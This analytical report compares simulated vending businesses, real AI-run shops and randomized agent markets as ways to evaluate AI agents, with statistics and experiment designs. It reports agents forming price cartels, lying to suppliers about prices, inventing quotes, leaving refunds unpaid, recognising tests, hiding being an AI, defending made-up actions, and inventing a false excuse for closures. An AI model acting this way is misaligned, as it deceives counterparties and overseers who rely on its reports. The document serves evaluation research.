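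Two equally collusive models would therefore show a gap this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that chance is below one in twenty. With 95 percent confidence, Fable 5's true rate is between about 47 and 91 percent, and Opus 4.8's is between about 14 and 61 percent. If Andon Labs had doubled the number of runs and found the same rates, p would have been about 0.008.

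Fable 5 probably colluded more than Opus 4.8. Andon Labs ran the extra simulations to check a pattern it had already seen, which is more reliable than searching many results for something striking. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and even allowing for that, it tried to coordinate more than twice as often. But even if the difference were certain, we could infer little from it about the next model.

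Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show why. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 played four games, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The same test gives p ≈ 0.005 for this difference, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The difference in rivals is a better explanation, because Opus 5 faced a model that suggested fixing prices, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded. Still, Opus 5.5 thought of colluding and rejected it on its own, so part of the change is probably in the model.

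Extrapolating from the conduct of earlier models would have wrongly predicted that Fable 5 would behave better than Opus 4.8 and that Opus 5.5 would form more cartels than Opus 5.

Different kinds of conduct also changed separately between models. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels but kept lying to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. An overall honesty score would average out such differences. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Five days later, an article described Opus 5's collusion in the simulation. Both results could be correct, since they come from different tests.

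OpenAI's models also changed. In the spring of 2026 they were the standard example of agents that made money honestly. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on GPT-5.5's "clean tactics", and Andon Labs agrees that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model at the time, never lied. Then GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it was never charged for. The claim that OpenAI's models don't cheat in this simulation had held for about five months after GPT-5.5.

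### What outlives a model

A measured rate, such as 9 cartels in 12 runs, goes out of date quickly. Other kinds of result may last longer.

Lists of the ways agents fail have lasted fairly well. Andon Labs drew its categories in August 2025 from machines with more than 500 users and six different models, so the categories didn't depend on the quirks of one model. Several of these failures have recurred in newer models. For example, Opus 4.6 made up competing offers in February 2026, Fable 5 did so in June, and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all did something similar in September. Tests of a new purchasing agent should therefore include a check for invented quotes, even though Opus 4.8 stopped producing them.

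But a list can also miss problems that appear in later models. In 2025 the typical shopkeeper believed almost anything a customer told it. Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite problem in the simulation. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were tests. A checklist written after the first office shop would have included many items on gullibility but probably none on excessive suspicion.

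A test method can outlast many models if it stays the same. Andon Labs has put more than 60 models through Vending-Bench 2, which makes the table of releases possible. A simulated year costs $476 in fees with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so six runs of even the more expensive model cost less than $5,000. Models can also still score much higher on the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong strategy would make about $63,000, nearly four times what Gemini 4 Carbon made.

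Andon Labs's method includes a rule for what counts as a lie. A false statement about prices counts only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule separates bad memory from dishonesty in much the same way for any model, as long as the model's reasoning is readable and roughly reflects what it is doing.

The same score on an unchanged test may not measure quite the same thing for later models, because they may have learned about the test from reports on earlier ones. Fable 5.2 remembered the paper on the simulation, including how the simulation calculates sales. Mowshowitz also notes in the review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

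Some findings about scaffolds last much longer than others. The advice to lower the reasoning effort lasted twelve days. It held for Opus 4.8 but not for Fable 5, which did about equally badly at every setting.

The need for records outside the model has held up much better. Context windows have grown since the first office shop, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can each take in about a million tokens, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. But a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens during a simulated year, so even these larger windows hold less than 2 percent of them. An agent that runs a business for years will need good records for some time. Similarly, no agent can price above cost if its tools don't show it the cost, however clever the model is.

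It is harder to say whether a particular change to a scaffold will still help the next model. In a robotics experiment by Robocurve, new control software let GPT-6 Astra stand up three bottles in 10 of 10 attempts instead of 5 of 10, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that this took no new model. That makes the result good evidence that scaffolds matter, but it also means the result can't show that the benefit would survive a change of model.

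A finding would hold longest if it traced a model's behavior to the way developers train models. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' suggestion that Opus 4.6's conduct may come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching a goal. Developers still train models this way, so if the suggestion is right, the problem should recur in new models and at more than one company. It has recurred in GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 4.8 also fits the suggestion, since Anthropic left out some of its business training and the deception mostly went away.

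GPT-6 Astra is the main difficulty for this explanation. OpenAI surely used a great deal of reinforcement learning on it, and it made more money than GPT-6 Sol without lying, so this kind of training doesn't have to produce a dishonest shopkeeper. It may create pressure toward dishonesty that developers only sometimes counteract. That would explain why the problem keeps returning, but it wouldn't help much in predicting whether the next model will have it.

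Eagerness to please seems similarly likely to last, because developers still train models to be helpful assistants. The first office agent gave in to customers in the spring of 2025, and the boutique's agent, running on Fable 5, was still excusing late arrivals in July 2026. These are different kinds of leniency, but the tendency has appeared over sixteen months and several generations of Claude, which no single shop could have shown.

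### "A bit boring"

Petersson said the office machine had become "a bit boring" about six months after it was installed, which could mean either that the agent had learned to run a shop or that the shop had become easier to run.

The rebuilt agent had become better at setting prices, and the problem may have been mostly solved for that machine in that office.

But the newsroom trial came only a month or two later, and its agents went broke even after Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over. This shows that putting a newer model in charge of a vending machine was not enough to make the business succeed, though the two shops differed too much for it to prove that the office agent would have failed too.

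The simulation results support the same conclusion. Until February 2026, no model had made more than $5,478 in the simulation, less than a tenth of what a strong strategy could earn. The office shop bought from Andon Labs, which had no reason to cheat it, and its customers were losing interest in tricking the agent. It seems likely that the agent improved somewhat and the test became much easier.

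## How could a shop experiment be designed so that its results transfer?

So many things changed together in Anthropic's office shop that no one can say why it became profitable. An operator could find out what the model contributed by changing only the model, at random times, in several shops at once.

### Six machines and three managers

Suppose a company puts similar vending machines in six workplaces, preferably not all of them AI companies or newspapers. Three managers take four-week turns running each machine. Two are language models with the same scaffold, and the third is a person with the same tools who answers customers through the same chat channel. The managers can take their turns in six possible orders, and the company randomly assigns each machine a different one, so each manager runs two machines at any time.

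The experiment takes twelve weeks. The company ignores the first week of each turn, because customers may still have discount codes from the previous manager or expect the same leniency. It tells customers that the manager may be an AI or a person but not which, so all three should attract about as many jokers and sightseers. (The models' replies would need a delay, or customers could spot the person by how slowly they type.)

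A person running the same shop would show how hard it is to run. Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in Andon Labs' simulation in May 2025, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, but no human baseline has been published for any of the real shops. A fixed set of rules for pricing and restocking would be a cheaper comparison. But rules can't respond to a customer who pleads for a discount, so they would provide a baseline for profit but not for generosity.

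If a shop has human staff, the experiment should compare its results with those the same staff get without the agent. A clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores the agent's instructions, and he told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store." This makes it hard to tell how much the agent affected that shop's results.

Before the first sale, the company publishes the main outcome it will measure. A good choice would be the share of requests in which the manager knows the cost price and still gives money away without a good reason, whether as a discount, refund, credit or free item. In the office shop's second phase, discounts fell while refunds tripled, so an operator who picked the measure afterwards could have reported either progress or decline.

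Two raters who don't know which manager was on duty label each request as good-faith or adversarial. Experimenters can then calculate a failure rate for each type of request and reweight the results for a different mix of customers. The raters should see only the customer's opening message, because a customer who starts in good faith may try tricks after finding that the manager gives in easily. If the raters read on, the more lenient manager would seem to have had more adversarial customers, and some of its failures would be wrongly attributed to them. The drawback is that the raters will miss tricks that start with an innocent message.

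To learn more about the manager's aims, the company could also hire a few shoppers to send requests for real goods. The manager would always be able to see the cost price, and a coin toss would decide whether a shopper added a plea, such as a story about a bad week, to an otherwise identical message.

| Feature | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Six workplaces | one office's peculiar customers | they are all still office workers buying snacks |
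| Managers assigned by lot and swapped | mistaking the effect of the season, the site or fading novelty for the model's | the result may depend on the shared scaffold |
| A human manager | blaming an agent for a difficult shop | one person may be unusually good or bad at the job |
| Outcome fixed in advance | choosing a flattering measure afterwards | the chosen measure may be a poor one |
| Labels from raters who don't know the manager | an unusual mix of customers | some kinds of customer never come |
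| Matched requests | mistaking ignorance for generosity | the sums are small, and an agent may suspect a test |

None of these features raises the stakes or slows the replacement of models. At the recent pace of about one new Claude model every six weeks, two more would come out during the experiment.

### How many requests are enough?

Suppose that one model fails on 10 percent of requests and the other on 20 percent. The company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (a power of 80 percent), and accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference between two equally good models. With p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.20 and their average p̄ = 0.15, the number of requests each model needs is

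n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two terms in the square brackets are about 0.990 and 0.421, so n is about 199.

Requests in the same shop in the same week are not independent, so the figure of 199 needs the same correction as the audit of 3,000 sales. With 50 requests per shop-week and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the correction multiplies 199 by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each model then needs about 687 requests, which takes 14 shop-weeks. The 0.05 is an assumption, and with a correlation of 0.2 each model would need 43 shop-weeks.

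The six machines provide 18 usable shop-weeks per model, so the experiment is large enough if the correlation is 0.05. At that correlation, it is also just large enough to compare the models on good-faith requests alone, if those make up half of the total. With 25 good-faith requests per shop each week, the multiplier falls to 2.2, so each model needs 438 of them and would receive 450.

Smaller differences would take too long to detect. Distinguishing a 10 percent failure rate from a 12 percent one would require more than 13,000 requests per model, or about five years of trade at one machine, and the developers would have retired both models long before then.

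### A market with random assignment

Anthropic has already run a commercial experiment in which it assigned models at random. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 employees in San Francisco, who wanted to sell things like a snowboard or a broken folding bike. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into prompts for their agents and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

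Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In Runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The employees knew that only one run would count, but didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey. It was Run A, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

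People completed about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In a broader analysis of all 782 deals that accounted for which model was buying, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. An item offered by Opus was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but luck could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.057).

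Anthropic assigned the models at random and used the same people and goods in every run, so it can attribute the extra deals to the model with some confidence. A single shop running one model at a time can't support such a conclusion. The price estimates are a little weaker because the agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities. Anthropic could run the same week four times because the employees had no part in the bargaining. In an ordinary shop, the customers bargain with the agent themselves, and they would remember the first run if the week were repeated.

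But people carried out only the deals from a run without Haiku. The comparison between models comes from the two mixed runs, whose deals existed only on Slack. This probably didn't affect the bargaining much, unless the agents could tell which run was real, but it means the experiment compared the models using real goods and wishes rather than completed sales.

Opus's advantage may also depend on which models the other agents use. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. Some of that gap may come from differences in the goods. But if Opus gained partly because Haiku bargained badly, its advantage would shrink once everyone had Opus.

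Project Deal is better evidence about agents' skill than about their aims. A Haiku buyer may overpay because it negotiates poorly or because it is too eager to agree, and the price alone can't distinguish the two. Anthropic also compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with everyone else and found no significant benefit. But people chose their own instructions, and sellers who requested aggressive bargaining had also asked for about $26 more per item in their interviews, so they differed from the others in more than style. Anthropic could have assigned the instructions at random, as it did the models.

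Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Fairness ratings were almost identical (4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's, on a scale where 4 is fair). But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's. That sample is too small to show whether people noticed. If 17 in 28 were the true rate, a survey would need about 170 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference.

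### Replaying one decision

A shop experiment may run for months without a second incident like the "Happy Hour", when a vending agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A researcher with the full log can replay the incident by restoring everything the model had in its context just before it replied to the customer, including the prompt, messages and records. The researcher then has the model write that reply 200 times. If it accepts the deal in 120 of them, the original acceptance was not a rare outcome.

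Next, the researcher changes one thing and runs the replay another 200 times. One version might reduce the credit to $50 and the price to $1, another might add an instruction to check every promotion for losses, and a third might use a newer model. Since every run starts from the same situation, a clear difference between two versions must come from the change.

OpenAI uses a version of this method before it releases a model. It takes recent conversations, removes the older model's response from each and has the new model write a replacement. Its researchers look for new kinds of misbehavior in these replacements and estimate how common each kind will be. After the release, they check these estimates against real conversations. A shop's operator could check forecasts the same way each time it changed models.

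Logs can become misleading as they age. OpenAI had five of its models write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of problem in those responses with the rates in its own recent traffic. OpenAI warns that older conversations may not produce the same failures, or may produce them at different rates. People who have spent a year trying to trick AI shopkeepers probably use different tricks than people used in spring 2025.

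Replay also makes the model less likely to recognize a test, because it responds to what real people wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* goes further and states that the model doesn't realize it is being tested. That is less likely to be true once a researcher edits the log. An order for $5 million of crisps sent to a snack machine looks like a test or a joke. To make the sum believable, the researcher would have to turn the shop into a wholesaler and the customer into a supermarket chain, which would change much more than the sum.

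The bigger limitation is that the customer's recorded messages may no longer fit after the new model's first reply. Suppose the original agent granted a discount and the customer wrote back "thanks, you're the best". If the new model refuses the discount, that message no longer makes sense. The experimenter then needs a substitute for it, which in practice usually comes from another language model.

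*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that replaying decisions in a simulator correctly measures the average effect of a different action. The proof relies on the replay restoring the simulator's hidden state as well as the visible history. A real customer's hidden state includes how much they want the discount, how long they are willing to argue and whether they are joking. The chat log doesn't record these, so no replay can restore them.

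Simulated customers can also introduce errors. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found a "look-ahead bias" in simulators trained on conversations whose labels describe the whole exchange. If the label reveals that the customer will end up with a free cube, the simulated customer may argue like someone who knows they will win. The study's remedy is to guide the simulator one step at a time, using only what has happened so far. This removes the hint about the ending but doesn't reproduce a real customer's patience.

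Each reply in a replay is therefore less trustworthy than the one before. Backlund thought the office agents resisted short tricks but gave in to stories built up over ten or more messages, where replay is least reliable. A researcher could start the replay just after the tenth message, but the new model would then continue a conversation in which another model had already half agreed, and it might never have let the conversation get that far itself.

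An agent's tools cause a similar problem. If the new model searches for a product that the original agent never looked up, the log contains no result to give it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports promising results for agents that use many tools, but describes the problem as a challenge rather than one OpenAI has solved.

### Simulated machines, real sales records

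Researchers can use real data to simulate a whole business instead of replaying one conversation. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a single agent 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days. Six were at factories and similar worksites, two on campuses, four in residential buildings, six in commercial places such as hotels, and two in offices. The agent started with 40,000 yuan and had to choose among 1,372 products, order them three days ahead and pay 35 yuan for each visit to a machine.

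The demand model comes from six months of sales at 99 real machines, which sold 220,128 items. To test it, Shi and colleagues estimated its settings from earlier records and had it predict eight weeks of sales at 67 of the machines. It predicted total sales to within 0.7 percent. It was much less accurate for individual machines in individual weeks, where its errors added up to 47 percent of sales. That was only somewhat better than the 56 percent for a forecast that repeated each machine's average over the previous four weeks.

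The records also help in planning real experiments. After Shi and colleagues removed the weekday pattern, a machine's sales on consecutive days had a correlation of 0.21. If the correlation fades steadily over the following days, 30 days of trade contain about as much information on average sales as 20 independent days would. This applies to sales, and the correlation between requests for favors might be quite different.

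Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple set of rules that set stock levels from the last 30 days of sales, restocked every week and tried out small price changes. The rules ended with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol ended with about 309,000, but the other four models ended with between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs (three per model) finished with more than the starting capital, so they would all have looked successful without the comparison, but 12 of them did worse than the rules.

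Judging the models by a single outcome would have been risky here too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16 percent of its stock, the least of any model, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all site-days.

Real data covers only part of the simulation. Shi and colleagues chose the profit margins and customers' sensitivity to price themselves, and they did not check that sensitivity against real behavior. With their settings, a 10 percent price increase makes a product 20 to 28 percent less attractive, depending on the type of site. If real customers care less about price, a model that charges too much in the simulation might do well in practice. *ProCause* (2025), a study of how to evaluate automated business decisions, similarly warns that simulators fitted to real data can still mislead if they are wrong about what would have happened after a different decision.

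All 15 runs also used the same simulated world and random seed. They show how much a model's own choices vary from run to run, but not whether the ranking would be the same in another city or year.

AutoVend's customers never write to the agent, and the agent is told in its prompt that there is no human user. Nobody can plead for a discount, so the simulation can't measure an agent's eagerness to please. The agent also has little temptation to cheat, because it pays a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired item it sells, far more than it could earn on a snack. An honest agent and a greedy one would both avoid selling expired items. To learn about the agents' aims, Shi and colleagues could drop the fine in some runs, tell the agent that expired food makes people ill, and see which models still sell it.

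### Many shops, chosen by their owners

On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform it uses to run its own shops, vending machines and radio stations, and opened a waitlist for outsiders who want to run businesses on it. The owner sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos assigns tasks to other agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and a bank account. The announcement, quoted by Slashdot, says Andon Labs wants to enable "many more real-world experiments across many more domains" than it could run itself. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that the businesses already on the platform are still losing money.

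One of the main weaknesses of the existing evidence is that it comes from a handful of sites selling snacks, gifts and coffee. Studying a hundred firms in different trades would help by adding new suppliers, customers and laws. It would also help distinguish, as Andon Labs does in the announcement, mistakes that will disappear as models get smarter from worrying behavior that will get worse. If a pattern became more common with each new model in dozens of unrelated businesses, that would be much better evidence of worsening behavior than anything from one boutique.

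But the owners are self-selected. People who join a waitlist for autonomous companies probably like AI, forgive its mistakes and pick businesses they expect it to run well. Andon Labs also offers some teams grants to test the platform, which can help them withstand losses for longer. All the businesses would still share Andon Labs' scaffold. Owners can also step in at any level, so a firm may be profitable because its owner watches it closely.

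Failures may also disappear from the results. Suppose 100 businesses join, 40 make money and 60 lose it, and half of the losing ones quit within a year. Of the 70 that remain, 57 percent are profitable, compared with 40 percent of all those that joined.

Andon Labs could solve some of these problems cheaply. It could admit applicants from the waitlist by lottery and compare their businesses with those still waiting to measure the platform's effect. It could also assign models to the admitted businesses at random, record every human intervention, and report results for all businesses, including those that quit. With a few hundred businesses, it could detect differences between models that it could not detect with six vending machines.

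The results would still apply only to the kind of business that signs up. A hospital's purchasing department probably won't join the waitlist, and neither will a company that wants to hide how its agents treat customers.

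## Should such experiments come before controlled evaluations?

Anthropic and Andon Labs both run controlled evaluations as well as shops, and hardly anyone wants to give up either, so the dispute is about which should come first. A developer with a few months before its next release has to decide whether to spend them running a real business or more simulated ones.

Anthropic argues that simulations "only get you so far" and values the shop for the variety of situations it produced. A simulation can include only situations that somebody has thought of, and nobody had thought of most of these. Staff tried to buy gold bars from the agent below the market price. Petersson told Latent Space that when the agent held a vote to name its new CEO agent, one employee convinced it that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had pledged the votes of his whole workforce. The agent therefore counted 164,000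 votes for that employee's suggestion. Colleagues then persuaded it that the vote was for the job itself, and it briefly considered a member of staff its CEO.

Andon Labs thinks AI-run businesses are coming anyway. Its founders wrote in a blog post, quoted by the Observer, that they would rather be "running it first while monitoring every interaction". The company uses what it learns to improve its benchmarks. Petersson told Latent Space that the failures are a kind of data set that might help people design workplaces where having an AI boss isn't miserable. He also wants policymakers to see agents at work, because he thinks a proposal to pause AI development sounds ridiculous to anyone who believes AI is just chatbots.

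An experiment doesn't need a shop to make an impression on policymakers. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the company's simulated blackmail test was meant to give policymakers something visceral. Developers can also run a controlled evaluation before releasing a model, while they can still retrain it, and can repeat one situation hundreds of times.

The boutique has attracted the harshest criticism. A reporter for SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that even someone with almost no scientific training could see the experiment "hasn't been set up to yield proper results". Barmann saw no clear purpose in the store except marketing, and admitted that his own article was helping to promote it. Petersson's own comments lend such critics some support. He told Latent Space that Andon Labs chooses projects by asking what would be fun, and that a real vending machine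 sounded fun and "maybe also scientifically useful".

A marketing motive can affect which results the public hears about, even if it doesn't make them false. Fortune (2026) describes the premise of the office machine as a business that an AI runs with no human input, and quotes Petersson's view that humans couldn't do much better. Anthropic's own report says the agents needed a great deal of human support.

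### Had a controlled test found it first?

If controlled tests had already found the shops' failures, running the shops mostly confirmed those findings at greater expense. Earlier tests had found most of the well-known failures, or closely similar ones.

| Failure in a shop | Earlier controlled finding |
|---|---|
| Agents chatting all night about "eternal transcendence" | yes, in tests of Claude 4 |
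| Breaking down over a small problem | yes, in the original Vending-Bench |
| Inventing a tool and defending the lie | yes, in an older OpenAI model |
| Hiding that it is an AI to get something done | yes, in GPT-4 |
| Giving in to customers | yes, but without an assigned profit goal |
| Losing its own staff handbook and excusing lateness | memory loss yes, leniency toward staff apparently not |
| Recognizing a forgery, then obeying it after a talk with another agent | apparently not |

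The talk of transcendence is the clearest repeat of an earlier finding, as Anthropic notes in a footnote. The Claude 4 system card, from May 2025, reports that two copies of the model talking freely tended to drift into discussing consciousness and cosmic unity, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss attractor state". The same drift appeared in about 13 percent of test conversations in which the models had a task to do. Anthropic did learn one new practical detail from the shop, that more aggressive prompting largely stopped the nightly chats.

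The simulation had also produced a breakdown before the office shop did. When the FBI didn't answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's complaint about a $2 fee, the model wrote increasingly urgent messages in capital letters. In the summer of 2025, a real vending agent reacted similarly when Andon Labs' staff took half an hour to handle some refunds. The agent's notes, which Andon Labs published, describe a "nuclear payment apocalypse".

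The invented shopping tool has a close precedent too. Transluce, a research lab, reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025) that OpenAI's o3 made up actions it had never taken, such as running code on a laptop, and defended them when challenged. An earlier model had also hidden that it was an AI. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

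"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) had documented AI assistants' eagerness to please, showing that they often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. But those assistants were not responsible for protecting an owner's profit.

This comparison slightly undervalues the shops. "Giving in to users" is so broad that almost anyone could find an earlier example after hearing about the tungsten cubes. Someone in early 2025 who had read every published test would probably have predicted that customers could talk the agent into things, but not that it would abolish its discounts and bring them back within days.

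On the other hand, the most worrying finding about the agents' aims came from the simulation, where Opus 4.6 left refunds unpaid and formed price cartels. Nothing like this had been reported from any shop. The office shop may have contributed to the finding, because the original simulation had no customers who demanded refunds, and Andon Labs added them only after months of dealing with real ones.

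The findings that only the shops produced concern people and organizations more than models. Andon Labs learned from its first shop that customers wanted special orders, and from a copied Slack profile that its agents identified users only by name. SFGate reported that the employee the boutique dismissed had also left the shop unattended during shifts and charged snacks to its credit card. Simulating a vending machine would not have shown how staff behave when their manager can't see them.

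The boutique also closed on weekends for a while. When asked why, its agent said the break let the team recharge. Backlund found that the agent had scheduled people for those weekends. It had lost track of its scheduling tool, kept its own confused notes instead, and then made up a considerate reason for the closures. Managers who rely on an agent's explanations would want to know about this failure, which took a real schedule with real employees to reveal.

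Petersson cares about failures that get worse from one model to the next, which is a good way to decide which discoveries matter. When Andon Labs put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in control of a small robot with a broken charger, the model wrote a musical about its situation as the battery ran down. Later models did this much less, so Petersson lost interest. Researchers have used the simulation to track lying and collusion through many releases, but nobody has tracked the failures seen only in the shops in the same way, so we can't tell which of them will matter for future agents.

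### What a month of the boutique would buy

Petersson said Andon Labs had done about ten simulated runs per model. At $476 to $810 in model fees per simulated year, ten runs would cost $4,760 to $8,100. The boutique lost $6,300 to $8,300 a month, according to its agent's estimates in May. One month of the boutique therefore costs about as much as ten simulated years, and it provides only one month of data on one model.

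The café was more expensive at first, partly because of its setup costs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café spent more than $16,000 of its budget in about its first month.

These figures leave out the cost of the people who watch the agents, which may well be the largest expense. In August 2025, staff at Andon Labs, a company of about ten people, still read almost every customer conversation from only a few vending machines. They also had other models look for misconduct, but each model saw only a short stretch of messages and often couldn't tell whether the agent was telling the truth.

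Simulation transcripts also need to be read. A run contains hundreds of millions of tokens, and Petersson thinks it is wasteful to keep only the final balance. Andon Labs discovered Opus 4.6's lies because it asked another model to search the transcripts. A developer that looks only at profits, even across fifty runs, could miss the most important result.

### Ten million agents already at work

Researchers could also study agents that people already use. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's competing agent, by October.

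Some accounts may never be used, but an average of one task per account would still be far more than all the shops have handled. A failure that happens once in a million tasks would occur about ten times in ten million. Andon Labs' seven vending machines, with roughly 2,800 sales, had a 0.3 percent chance of producing it even once. Novelty and office jokes should also matter less among so many users.

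A personal agent, though, works for the person who writes to it, so its records would contain few cases like the office shop's, in which a customer wanted something that would cost the owner money. Its records would be better evidence on whether agents deceive outsiders to get their owners a lower price, as Opus 4.6 did with simulated suppliers.

The companies can see most of this data, including messages, purchases and perhaps the model's reasoning. A user sees only their own account. A merchant sees the emails and orders that reach it, and a payment company sees disputed charges. Neither can see what information the agent had when it made a claim, so they can't tell a lie from an error.

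Companies have good reasons not to publish such records, since emails and purchases reveal a great deal about a person. A company might also prefer to keep a high rate of misconduct private. It could protect users and still be open by letting outside researchers analyze the records on its computers and publish only totals.

| | Simulated business | Shop experiment | Agents in mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
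| Cost | $476 to $810 in model fees per year of trade | about $14,300 a month for the boutique, before revenue | low for the company, which runs the agents anyway |
| Repeatability | the same starting point as often as the tester likes | each month happens once | many similar cases, none identical |
| Isolating causes | strong, because the tester can change one line of a prompt | weak, unless the operator assigns models at random | strong if the company assigns versions at random |
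| Realism | customers are equations or other models | real people, though often unusual ones | ordinary users and real merchants |
| High stakes | any sum, at no risk, if the agent believes it | only what the operator can afford to lose | real, and so are the losses |

A simulation is the only one of the three that can test how a model handles $10 million without risking real money. But the model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

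### People who never agreed to take part

The café agent's mistakes took up real suppliers' time, which a simulation would have avoided. The agent repeatedly emailed them with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel orders. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back for revision. Willison considers it unethical to take up people's time this way without their consent, and he wants human operators to check any outgoing action that affects others. He compares the café to an earlier experiment, AI Village, whose agents annoyed the programmer Rob Pike with unsolicited thank-you emails.

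A supplier can charge extra for rush changes or drop the customer, but a permit office has to deal with everyone who applies. Human café owners submit bad drawings too, but the effort of making each one limits how many they send. An agent can produce a hundred with almost no effort.

Andon Labs has mostly defended its treatment of employees. In TVN's *Estocolmo experimenta con una cafetería completamente dirigida por IA*, Hanna Petersson says the company would have intervened if the agent had set poor pay, and that it wants to find the ethical problems before such workplaces become common. The same article reports that the agent messages a barista at all hours of the night and doesn't remember his requests for leave. The barista knew who his boss would be, but customers may not know that an AI runs the café. In Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's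 KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

The company seems unlikely to accept Willison's remedy in general. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", presumably because people who approve hundreds of actions a day stop reading them. But a human reviewer stopped the vending agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Andon Labs said in its report on that incident that it would keep people in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain of its safeguards.

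The incident also suggests that Willison's check would do little harm to the research. Andon Labs knew what the agent would have done once it had written the email and tried to send it, so blocking the message deprived the experiment only of MIT's reply. Replies matter more in a long negotiation, so for those the operator could recruit suppliers who agree to take part and pay them for their time. These suppliers would probably be more patient than average, but that seems an acceptable drawback if it avoids experimenting on people who haven't agreed to it.

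### When is another shop worth the money?

A simple rule helps with the choice between methods:

expected value = p × G − C

Here p is the chance that the result changes a decision, G is the gain from that change, and C is the cost, which should include the time of people outside the experiment. By this rule, a result that would not change any decision has no value, even if it is fascinating.

Suppose a developer about to release a purchasing agent must decide whether a person has to approve each large order, and that correcting a wrong decision would save $5 million. The developer could buy 50 simulated years at $810 each and pay staff an assumed $60,000 to review them. Or it could run a shop like the boutique for three months, losing about $21,900 at the midpoint of the agent's estimates, and pay an assumed $150,000 for supervision. Assume that the simulations have a 10 percent chance of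 changing the decision and the shop has a 4 percent chance. The shop's chance is lower because it tests one model once, and the developer may have replaced that model by the end.

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that agents must identify themselves as AI when they write to a business and must name a person who can correct their mistakes. Assume the right decision would be worth $20 million more than the wrong one, mostly in time saved for other people. The regulator could test agents on simulated suppliers, pay real suppliers to record the hours they spend on agents' mistakes, or inspect the records of companies whose agents are widely used.

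| Option | Chance of changing the decision | Gain | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: 50 simulated years | 10% | $5 million | $100,500 | $399,500 |
| Developer: three months of a shop | 4% | $5 million | $171,900 | $28,100 |
| Regulator: simulated suppliers | 3% | $20 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
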